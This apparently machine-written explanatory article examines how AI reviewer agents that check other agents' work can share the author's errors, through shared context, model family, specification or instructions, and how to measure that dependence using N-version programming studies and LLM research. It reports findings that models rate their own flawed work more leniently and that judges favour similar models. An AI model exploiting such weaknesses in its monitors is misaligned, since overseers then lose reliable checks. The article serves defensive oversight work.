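# Making AI reviewer agents independent of the agents they check

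## What makes one agent's review independent of another's work?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in steps. The model reads some text, chooses an action such as opening a file or running a command, reads the result and continues. Companies use such agents to write software, documents and analyses faster than people can check them, and many use a second agent to check the work. The author agent produces the work, and the reviewer agent checks it. The artifact is the work under review, such as a code change, a report or an answer to a question. The specification states what the artifact has to do and is separate from it.

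A review is useful to the extent that the reviewer makes different mistakes from the author. If the reviewer repeats the author's mistake, its approval raises everyone's confidence without adding information. Whether the reviewer repeats the mistake depends a good deal on what the two agents have in common.

### From artifact to verdict

A language model uses two sources of information when it works on a task. Its weights, the numbers set by training, hold what it learned from its training data. Its context holds the text of the current session, which is one continuous exchange. According to Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, the context window contains every message, every file the agent has read and the output of every command. A new session keeps the weights but drops the earlier text.

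A model family is a developer's line of models that share training data, methods or ancestry, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini. In self-review, the model that wrote an artifact also reviews it, either in the same session or in a fresh one. Cross-family review uses a model from another family. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that automate scientific work, notes that these systems usually take their reviewers from the same family as the model that wrote the work. In OpenAI's coding product, for example, the author and reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

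Review tools follow similar steps. UT Austin's *Models should verify each other*, a set of course slides, describes a fairly complete version for code. After the author agent finishes, a script records the change as a diff, a list of the lines added and removed, so anyone can later tell which version the reviewer saw. The script then starts a different model with written instructions that name the artifact and the acceptance criteria. The reviewer may read the rest of the project but may not edit it. It returns a memo of numbered findings, each with a location, a class and a severity. The author agent must answer each finding exactly once, by changing the work, pushing back with evidence, investigating further or acknowledging a minor point. The reviewer checks those answers in the next round. If a serious finding survives the last permitted round, the disagreement goes to a human, because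 reaching the round limit does not count as approval.

Systems differ in how the review ends. In *Controlled Knowledge Engineering for Taxonomy Induction with Tool-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), an agent sorts entities into a taxonomy and a reviewer returns either PASS or REVISION. PASS ends the work, while REVISION puts the reviewer's reasons at the start of the sorting agent's context and restarts the loop, for a limited number of rounds. In Anthropic's *Code Review*, a commercial service, several agents look for different kinds of fault in parallel, and a further step checks their candidates against the behaviour of the code. The service posts the remaining findings as comments, which give no verdict and never block the change. Measuring this kind of reviewer requires first deciding which comments count as a rejection.

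### A refund rule and four sources of shared error

Suppose an online shop's specification allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. An author agent writes a function that counts the 30 days from the order date instead, and adds a comment that the window is "implemented as specified". A customer orders on 1 March, receives the parcel on 10 March and requests a refund on 5 April. The shop owes her the refund because only 26 days have passed since delivery, but the function rejects her request because 35 days have passed since the order. The author agent also wrote a test, which passes because it uses an order delivered on the day of purchase, so the two dates are the same.

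A reviewer agent approves the function. There are four things it may have shared with the author that would explain this.

A reviewer working in the author's session reads a long exchange in which the clock starts at the order date from the first plan onward, and then reads the note. Everything in the context affects what a model writes next, and UT Austin's *Sequential subagents* calls agreement the easy continuation. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, defines context independence as the absence of this influence. The reviewer's findings should follow P(findings | artifact) and not P(findings | artifact, *G*), where *G* is the transcript of the conversation that produced the artifact. Removing the transcript may help even though it gives the reviewer no new information. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical model of multi-agent systems, offers the hypothesis that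 a fresh context changes how an agent with limited capacity processes the evidence it already has.

A fresh session can still include text that the author agent wrote. Claude Code can start a subagent, a helper with its own context. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, this helper receives a task message written by the calling agent, the project's standing instructions and a snapshot of the repository that can include recent commits. If the author agent writes "check the 30 days from the order date" in the task message, it passes its error to the reviewer. The reviewer also sees the note above the function, because the note is part of the file. Withholding the author's explanation is therefore a separate technique from opening a new session. *CoWriter* (2026), a system for writing documents with a model, restricts its reviewer in both ways. The reviewer reads the current draft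 and the stated writing goal and can look up source material, but it can't see the chat history.

**The same model.** If most shop policies in a model's training data count days from the order date, the model may read "within 30 days" that way in any session, even a fresh one. *QED* (2026), an open-source system for writing mathematical proofs, distinguishes this problem from the previous one. Separate calls keep the author's text from leaking into the check, but the shared model's reasoning habits remain. The proposed remedy is a reviewer from another model family, though Song cautions that a different developer doesn't guarantee different training data or unrelated errors.

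**The same specification.** The refund specification is correct, but if an employee had typed "within 30 days of the order" when the shop's published terms promise 30 days from delivery, the author agent would have followed it, and a careful reviewer from any model family would have confirmed the match. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, notes that several agents that inherit one premise or source may all reproduce its error, so a large majority can reflect a single mistake. The findings memo in the UT Austin slides has a "premise" class for goals or assumptions that are themselves wrong, and a human decides those cases.

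One could also hide the specification from the reviewer, which Song calls information restriction, so that the reviewer cannot inherit a mistake from it. But in the refund case, the reviewer would also lose the only sentence that shows the function is wrong. It would need another reason to suspect the function, perhaps that the shop's database holds a delivery date the function never uses.

Shared instructions can lead a reviewer to accept the author's mistakes. Many projects keep a file of standing instructions for every agent, which Claude Code calls CLAUDE.md. If that file contains the line "use the order date for all customer deadlines", the author will have followed it and the reviewer will treat the result as correct, even where the instruction is wrong. Claude Code's subagents load the file unless their definition switches it off, and Anthropic's review service also accepts a REVIEW.md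 file with instructions only for reviewers. The wording of the review request matters too, because "Confirm that this is ready" invites a different reading from "find a customer for whom this gives the wrong answer". The reviewer prompt in OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* presents the change as another engineer's work, which at least gives the model no reason to treat the code as its own.

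The techniques that developers use to make reviewers more independent each aim at one or another of these sources.

| Technique | Shared source it is meant to remove | How the refund error can still survive |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Text: the author's conversation | The note is in the file, and the model is the same |
| Withheld explanation | Text: the author's notes and reasoning | The same model misreads "30 days" again |
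| Review against the specification alone | Text: the author's account of the task | It survives if the specification has the wrong date |
| Reviewer from another family | Model | Both families learned the same habit |
| Adversarial instructions | Instructions | The reviewer attacks the code everywhere except the date |
| Several reviewers, with pooled findings or votes | None directly; pooling evens out chance differences between runs | All of them share the text, the model or the specification |

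Reviewing against the specification alone resembles an older practice in software engineering, independent verification and validation, in which a separate organisation checks the product. No technique in the table corrects a wrong specification. Correcting it requires a source outside the loop, such as the shop's published terms, a customer complaint or an employee who knows the policy.

### Measuring a reviewer

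Testing whether any of this works requires counting two kinds of mistakes. Suppose the author agent produces 100 artifacts, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer accepts or rejects each one.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong artifacts | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Correct artifacts | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of wrong artifacts that the reviewer rejects (12 of 20, or 60%). The false-rejection rate is the share of correct artifacts that it rejects (4 of 80, or 5%). Precision is the share of its rejections that are justified (12 of 16, or 75%). F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one number, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is 0.67 here and is low whenever either *P* or *R* is low.

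Plain accuracy makes reviewers look better than they are. This one decides 88 of the 100 cases correctly, but a reviewer that accepted everything would score 80. Precision has a different weakness because it depends on how often the author errs. If only 5 of the 100 artifacts were wrong, and the reviewer still caught 60% of wrong artifacts and rejected 5% of correct ones, it would reject three wrong artifacts and nearly five correct ones. Its precision would fall to about 39%.

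Studies also differ in what they count. Some count acceptances, which reverses the labels. Others count individual errors within an artifact. Song, for instance, uses 30 artifacts with five planted errors each, so the detection rate is the share of those 150 errors that the reviewer finds. The study can't calculate a false-rejection rate because no artifact is free of errors, and it has to use precision to measure false alarms.

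### Discriminability and the acceptance threshold

A reviewer that rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%, but it is useless because it gives the same verdict on the faulty refund function as on a correct one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, deals with this by separating discriminability from the acceptance threshold. Discriminability is how well the reviewer tells wrong work from right, and the acceptance threshold is how readily it accepts work, regardless of its discriminability.

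Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, apply the theory to reviewer agents by treating a justified rejection as a hit and the rejection of correct work as a false alarm. With *H* for the detection rate and *F* for the false-rejection rate, the standard formulas, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, also use, are:

- d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*). This is the distance between wrong and correct work as the reviewer perceives them, in standard deviations; zero means it cannot tell them apart.
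- c = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]. This is the criterion, the theory's name for the threshold; a negative value means the reviewer is quick to reject, a positive value that it is slow to.

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes roughly 1. The formulas assume that the evidence is equally spread out for wrong and correct work. They fail at rates of exactly 0% or 100%, where z is infinite, so Chen and colleagues apply a standard correction there.

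Suppose a team rewrites the instructions for the reviewer in the table to make it harsher, and it now rejects 18 of the 20 wrong artifacts and 20 of the 80 correct ones. Detection rises from 60% to 90%, but d′ barely changes, from 1.90 to 1.96, while c drops from 0.70 to −0.30. The reviewer is hardly any better at recognising faulty work and simply rejects more of everything. Its precision is now 47%, and its F1 has fallen to 0.62. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that two models can separate right from wrong equally well but have very different criteria, and that they then need different remedies.

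A low threshold for commenting may still be the right choice. Trębacz and colleagues value a reviewer's comment at *pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*A*, where *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* is the effort it saves if correct, *V* is the effort of checking it and *A* is the effort wasted by a false alarm. The comment is worth making when *p* exceeds (*V* + *A*)/(*S* + *A*). If checking takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another five, the reviewer should report a possible refund bug that would take up 300 minutes later on when the probability is above about 5%. For a naming quibble worth 20 minutes, the threshold is 60%. OpenAI's team made its deployed reviewer fairly strict and gave up some recall because it believed developers stop using a noisy tool. Anthropic warns users that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some, even in sound work.

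### Errors the author actually made

A reviewer can score well on all of these measures and still be no help to a particular author. Tests that use planted errors, or errors from many different models, show how well the reviewer detects faults in general. The author's own errors are a selected group, the ones its training, context and instructions led it into, and a reviewer that shares those things may be weak at catching them. The measure that matters is therefore how often the reviewer notices an error, given that the author has made one.

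Suppose an author agent and a reviewer agent each attempt the same 100 tasks alone, and each gets 20 wrong. Suppose also that the reviewer misses an error in the author's work exactly when it got that task wrong itself. If their failures are unrelated, the reviewer will have failed about 4 of the author's 20 failed tasks, so it catches about 16 of the errors. If both fail the same 20 tasks, it catches none. The reviewer's own failure rate is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from error correlation, the degree to which the two agents fail together more often than their separate failure rates imply.

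Whether a review is worth paying for depends on the same quantity. UT Austin's slides on subagents recommend delegating when the probability that the reviewer independently finds an error, times the cost of missing it, exceeds the cost of the review. Say the shop's author agent gets 20% of its changes wrong, a missed error costs $2,000, and a review costs $20, which is within the average range that Anthropic quotes for its service. The review pays for itself if the reviewer catches more than 5% of the author's errors. This calculation leaves out the cost of sending back correct work, which can easily exceed $20 with a harsher reviewer.

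## How is dependence between two checkers measured?

Suppose a team runs two reviewer agents, and each misses 40% of defects. Their misses are independent if the second reviewer also misses 40% of the defects that the first one missed. In that case, both reviewers will miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of all defects. The team can use this multiplication only if the misses are independent, even though the two separate miss rates are fairly easy to measure.

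A reviewer is usually more likely to miss a defect that another reviewer has missed, even if the two have never communicated, because some defects are harder to see than others. A refund function that crashes on every order is much easier to catch than one that counts from the wrong date and passes its own test. A defect that the first reviewer missed is more likely to be one of the hard ones.

### When some defects are harder than others

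The mathematics for measuring dependence comes from software engineering. In the 1980s engineers hoped to make critical systems safer with N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. Similar redundancy had worked for hardware, where components wear out at different times. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) asked what happens if the teams do work independently. They considered all the programmers who might take on the task and defined θ(x) as the share whose programs would fail on input x.

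The model carries over to reviewers if x is a defect and θ(x) is the probability that a reviewer misses it. For any one defect, two reviewers who work separately both miss it with probability θ(x) × θ(x). The share of all defects that both miss is the average of this square, which the definition of variance splits into two terms:

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average miss rate, so the first term is the product rule's estimate of joint misses. The second term measures how much difficulty varies from defect to defect. It can't be negative, so in this model that estimate is never too high, and it is exact only when every defect is equally hard.

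Say half the defects are easy, with θ = 0.1, and half are hard, with θ = 0.7. The average miss rate is 0.4, as before, and the product rule still gives 0.16. The true probability that both reviewers miss a defect is the average of 0.01 and 0.49, which is 0.25. The difference, 0.09, is the variance of θ. If the first reviewer misses a defect, the probability that it is hard rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the second reviewer's chance of missing it rises from 40% to 62.5%.

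Two fresh sessions of the same AI model, given the same prompt, fit the probability model's assumptions quite well because nothing passes between them, but they can still miss exactly the same defects. If the AI model always reaches the same verdict on the same artifact, θ is 1 for the 40% of defects it misses and 0 for the rest, so the second session catches no defects that the first missed.

Checkers with a low miss rate aren't necessarily independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example with five possible inputs. One input makes up 99% of use, and all the programs handle it correctly. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If two programs failed independently, both would fail together about 0.003% of the time, but the true rate is 0.37%, roughly a hundred times higher. The programs rarely fail, but when one does,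 the input is nearly always one of the few difficult ones.

Eckhardt and Lee calculated the effect of this on a majority vote, using a distribution of difficulty they thought plausible. A single program failed about twice in 10,000 runs. A vote among five programs cut that failure rate by a factor of about 100, but if the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 100,000. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took seventeen programs, when five independent ones would have been enough. On inputs that most programmers get wrong, adding programs makes the vote worse because it makes a wrong majority more likely.

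### When two checkers find different things hard

All this assumes that both checkers find the same defects difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption and let programs come from different development methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes:

P(both miss) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

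The covariance is positive if the defects that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Suppose A misses 10% of the defects in one half and 70% in the other, while B's rates are reversed. Each reviewer misses 40% of the defects on average, but the probability that both miss a defect is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 in either half, and therefore overall. This is less than half the 0.16 that independence would give.

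The phi coefficient, φ, puts these cases on one scale. It is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes, here whether each reviewer misses a defect. With mA and mB for the two miss rates:

φ = [P(both miss) − mA·mB] / √[mA(1 − mA)·mB(1 − mB)]

In the case of shared difficulties, φ is 0.09/0.24, or 0.375.

| Per 100 defects, each reviewer missing 40 | Both miss | Exactly one misses | Neither misses | φ |
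|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 16 | 48 | 36 | 0 |
| Same defects hard for both | 25 | 30 | 45 | 0.375 |
| Difficulties reversed | 7 | 66 | 27 | −0.375 |

With a larger panel, correlations like these determine the effective number of reviewers, meaning how many fully independent ones would carry the same information.

It is easy to describe two methods where the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other, but such pairs are hard to find in practice. Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in data from an experiment with planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming one in a real application. Even when the covariance is positive, a pair with one program from each method should do better than two programs from the same method, provided the methods are equally good on average and differ at all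 in which inputs are hard for them. This holds when one success is enough, as when either of two reviewers can block a change, but it can fail for a majority vote among three.

Adding a reviewer with a different pattern of misses can also be worse than adding another reviewer of the first type. Suppose the new reviewer misses 95% of the defects that are easy for the first reviewer and 65% of the hard ones. Its covariance with the first reviewer is negative, but the pair misses 27.5% of defects together, while two reviewers of the first type would miss 25%. The new reviewer misses too many defects overall for its different pattern of misses to make up for it.

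### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The specification had been used in an earlier experiment, and Knight and Leveson had rewritten it to remove the ambiguities found then. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and answered questions by email to avoid accidentally giving one student a hint.

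Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. Each got a different set of tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst gave correct results on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

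In one pair, program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 of a million tests, and program 20, from Irvine, failed 936. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would most likely never have failed together. But program 20 failed every test that program 8 failed, so it would have been worthless as a check on program 8. Yet φ for this pair is only about 0.59, because program 20 also failed 613 other tests, and φ can reach 1 only when the two failure rates are equal. The conditional rate, meaning how often the second checker fails when the first has failed, is therefore worth reporting too. For this pair it is 100% when program 8 is the first checker and 35% when program 20 is.

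About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For instance, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when they form an angle of 180 degrees, not only when the angle is zero. Knight and Leveson attribute this to a poor grasp of geometry, and they don't think the specification caused any of the shared faults. But programs with the same mistake didn't always fail on the same tests. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which rounding makes untrue in borderline cases. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but made two or more programs fail on the same test only eight times.

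The study drew an angry response. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some proponents of N-version programming had made inaccurate statements about their work. The original paper had already addressed several likely objections. One was that students aren't professionals, but the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also wrote a program with several shared faults. Another was that people taught at the same university make the same mistakes, but the common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson conceded that they had tested only one application, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines.

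Many, particularly in the United States, took the result as a reason to give up on N-version programming, but Littlewood and colleagues think this reads too much into it. When Knight and Leveson grouped their programs into threes and took a majority vote, the average group was about ten times as reliable as the average single program, although some groups did worse than some single programs. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, still recommended rules that isolate the teams from each other to make their work as independent as possible. But Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence for extremely reliable software.

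These positions are compatible. The experiment is a strong reason not to multiply failure rates, but a much weaker reason not to use a second checker. In the example with shared difficulties, the second reviewer still cuts the share of missed defects from 40% to 25%, although a team that multiplied the rates would have expected 16%.

### Wrong answers that language models share

Public leaderboards test many language models on the same questions, so they allow a similar comparison on a much larger scale. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. The leaderboard from the AI company Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions that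 both got wrong.

The average agreement rate between pairs of models was 0.42 on the Hugging Face data and 0.60 on HELM. Random picks among the wrong options would give rates of 0.127 and 1/3. These baselines differ because most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options and the HELM questions have four. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than the random baseline.

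Random choice is a very low baseline, though. Question writers choose wrong options that look plausible, and two models with nothing in common might both pick the most plausible one. As with the difficulty problem that Eckhardt and Lee identified, the question itself can produce agreement without any link between the models. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to correct and may attract the more accurate models.

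Comparing pairs of models on the same questions avoids part of this problem. In a regression on the Hugging Face data, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs did, and two models with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. On HELM, the effect of a shared company was only 2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models. That difference was 5 points on the Hugging Face data. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairs. The more accurate models again had more similar errors, but the effect of a shared company was too small to distinguish from zero.

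The regressions explain between 34% and 61% of the variation in similarity on the two leaderboards, so much of it has other causes. Some of the similarity is hard to guess from public information. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer picked the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection. A team that chose these models as author and reviewer because they came from different developers would have gained very little independence.

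Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Suppose the judge gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, another model gets 40 wrong, and 15 of these are the same questions. If the two pick the same wrong option on 60% of those 15, the judge marks nine wrong answers as correct. It also marks five correct answers as wrong, because it got those questions wrong. The other model therefore scores 64 instead of its true 60. In the study's data, judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and to underrate more accurate ones.

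This kind of judging is rather artificial, because the judge never reads the other model's work. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real review. Nine judge models read free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions and decided, without an answer key, whether each answer was right. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

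Across all the judges, models more similar to the judge got higher scores. Accuracy accounts for part of this, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for it. They do not claim that similarity causes the leniency. Showing that would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

In a separate analysis of 130 models, Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy from different developers and found that the more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so the trend probably isn't just due to strong models missing only the hardest questions. Both studies used models far weaker than those that now write and review code. If the trend has continued, the dependence between today's models is higher than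 these figures, but that is an extrapolation.

### The same wrong answer and the same missed defect

Goel and colleagues measured similarity with a new statistic, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It builds on error consistency, an older statistic that compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance. When two checkers have the same error rate, error consistency equals φ. Its weakness is that it counts any two wrong answers as agreement, so two models that were always wrong, but never in the same way, would be rated perfectly consistent.

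CAPA counts only matching answers as agreement:

κp = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer to a question, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models that are as accurate as these two and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. The measure is 0 when observed agreement equals chance agreement, and its maximum is 1.

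The difference can be large. If two models each get 40 out of 100 four-option questions wrong, and both are wrong on 25 of them, φ is 0.375 whichever wrong options they pick. CAPA is 0.49 if they always pick the same wrong option on those 25 questions and 0.06 if they never do. Eckhardt and Lee had made the same distinction between programs that fail on the same input with identical outputs and those that fail with different ones, but they counted both as coincident errors because either can be fatal in a flight control system.

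Which quantity matters depends on how the reviewer agent works. Suppose the reviewer of the refund function first works out the deadline itself, then compares its answer with the function's output. If it wrongly believes that the 30 days start when the parcel leaves the warehouse, it will still reject the function, which wrongly counts from the order date. It would approve the function only if it had the same wrong answer as the author, so agreement on wrong answers is the quantity that matters for this kind of reviewer.

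Most reviewers read the work and look for faults, which makes the link between solving and checking looser. A reviewer that would have written a function correctly may still approve a faulty version, perhaps because the comment above it reads "implemented as specified". Another may not know the right deadline but notice that the test covers only orders delivered on the day of purchase. Leaderboard data can't show how often either happens, because the models on a leaderboard answer questions and don't check work. When two reviewers overlook the same defect, there are also no wrong answers to compare, so dependence between them should be measured by counting the defects both miss.

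Figures like the 0.60 from HELM therefore can't go into the formula for joint misses. They measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong. In the earlier example, the author and reviewer each got 20 of 100 tasks wrong. With 60% agreement on wrong answers, a reviewer that compares answers would let through between 0 and 12 of the author's errors, depending on how many tasks both got wrong. If the two made errors independently, the expected number would be 2.4. Only a test on the author's own errors can narrow that range.

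## Does starting a new session remove the author's influence?

The easiest way to make a reviewer less dependent on the author is to run the same model in a new session. How much this helps depends on how many errors the reviewer was missing because of the author's conversation.

### What a same-session reviewer reads

Suppose the shop's developer asks the author agent for the refund function and then types "now review what you wrote". The model processes the whole exchange again before answering. The exchange contains the shop's instructions, a plan that counts the refund period from the order date, and possibly an early draft that used the delivery date, along with the author's reason for discarding it. It then contains the output of the passing test and the author's message that the function works as specified. The review request comes last, after a long text that mostly supports using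 the order date.

A reviewer in a new session gets the function, a request to check it, and whatever else the team passes on. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) estimates this at about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with 50,000 or more in a typical production session.

A session that looks new may still contain the old conversation. Claude Code can start a helper as a fork, which includes the conversation so far, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that fork mode is on by default. The handbook advises users to invoke the reviewer by name and to check from its first output that it hasn't received the drafting conversation.

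### Early results on self-correction

Part of the case for separate sessions comes from an experiment by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Models answered a question, reviewed their answer and then answered again, all in one exchange. On 200 school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two, a net loss of 13 correct answers. On a test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but they used the answer key to stop the process once the answer was right.

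When GPT-3.5 reviewed its own answers to the maths problems, it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. But the experiment had no fresh-session condition, so it doesn't show that reviewing in the same conversation caused the errors. The models are also three years old, and newer ones are trained to reason at length before they answer.

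### Text that the model treats as its own

A session's history could harm a review in several ways. The model may stay consistent with what the text already says, be more lenient with text it treats as its own, or lose track of details because the context is long. A new session deals with all of these at once, which is convenient for the user but makes it hard to tell which one matters.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of a model seeing an answer as its own. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city, and then asked for a final answer. The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid its first choice and 13.1% of the time when they showed it. This difference disappeared when they told the model that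 the visible answer came from another model.

Changing an answer more often isn't necessarily an improvement. But even without new information, the model was about 21 percentage points overconfident when it could see its own answer, and almost perfectly calibrated when the answer was hidden. The effect also has limits, because in a task that only involved saying which of two numbers was even, the model corrected a wrong answer that researchers had substituted for its own about three quarters of the time.

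Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer and checked whether the model still reached the right result. The "self-correction blind spot" is the relative loss when the error appears as the model's own:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with own error) / (success rate with user's error)

If a model recovers from 60 of 100 errors in the user's message but only 21 of the same errors in its own text, its blind spot is 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open-source models without special reasoning training was 64.5%. The errors ranged from off-by-one answers on trivial questions to mistakes in multi-step maths.

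This figure is limited evidence about reviewing because Tsui let the models continue writing after the error without asking them to check anything, whereas a same-session reviewer is explicitly asked to check. Tsui also planted the errors. In a separate test, Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them in the user's message so that they looked like someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

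Reasoning models have a small blind spot, and in some cases a negative one. Tsui attributes this to training data, because ordinary instruction data contains very few examples of self-correction, while data for reasoning models contains many. Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without reasoning, recovered from errors in its own text 89% of the time with reasoning and 4.5% without. Adding the word "Wait" after the error raised the rate without reasoning to 79%. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that even models without training in long reasoning could correct errors planted in their own working, so the ability seems to predate that training.

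Reasoning may not be enough when a model has to judge finished work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to code review. Models wrote patches for real software issues and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The researchers compared these ratings with the projects' test results using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one.

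| When the model rates its own patch | AUROC | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|
| In a new context | 0.99 | 3.3 |
| In the turn after writing it | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| In the same reply | 0.89 | 1.7 |

The d′ values are a conversion that assumes the same bell curves as before. The history raised the ratings of wrong patches more than those of correct ones, which made the models worse at telling them apart. With patches from another model, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as the rating model's own. In a related test with insecure code, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch in one of the self-review settings as in a new context.

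Stating who wrote the code made little difference. When insecure patches appeared in a user's message, the average rating typically changed by less than half a point out of ten depending on whether the prompt named the same model, another model or nobody as the author. A line such as "another engineer wrote this" is therefore a poor substitute for a new session. Kumaran and colleagues found a large effect from naming another model, but their task was a quiz with one-letter answers.

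Khullar and colleagues also varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating harmful code, and found that more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. This is compatible with Tsui's result, because Tsui's models could still correct an answer in progress. Khullar and colleagues used patches that each took a single step, so their study doesn't show what happens after hours of work. The wrong patches were also probably fairly easy to recognise, given the AUROC of 0.99, and real defects often aren't.

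### Earlier mistakes and long contexts

A long context can cause errors even if it contains no mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They then edited the history to control the share of wrong totals. With no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which they attribute to context length. When they added errors, accuracy fell further. Using a larger model didn't remove this second effect, but earlier mistakes didn't affect thinking models, which reason before each answer.

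The wrong totals appeared as the model's own earlier replies, so this experiment can't distinguish the effect of consistency with earlier text from the effect of ownership. It does show that length is a separate problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that inserting blocks of text into a similar task damaged a running count much more than the processing of the current item. A reviewer in a long session might read each line of the refund function correctly but lose track of a condition it read 40,000 tokens earlier. None of these experiments measured missed defects, so how often this happens in a review is unknown.

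*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a long session that had settled on the wrong target. GPT-6.1 Sol had spent 8.2 hours rebuilding a program called delta. When the researchers resumed that session, 52 of its next 55 comparisons with the original program checked syntax highlighting, although only one of the 173 failing tests concerned it. It passed no additional tests in the following hour. Two fresh sessions that started from the same code checked 37 and 22 features in their first hour, compared with 6 for the resumed session, and passed additional tests within half an hour. This was one resumed run on one task, and the agents were writing code, not reviewing it. On two other tasks, the old session kept improving, and a fresh session's early lead was only about half a point.

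### The Cross-Context Review experiment

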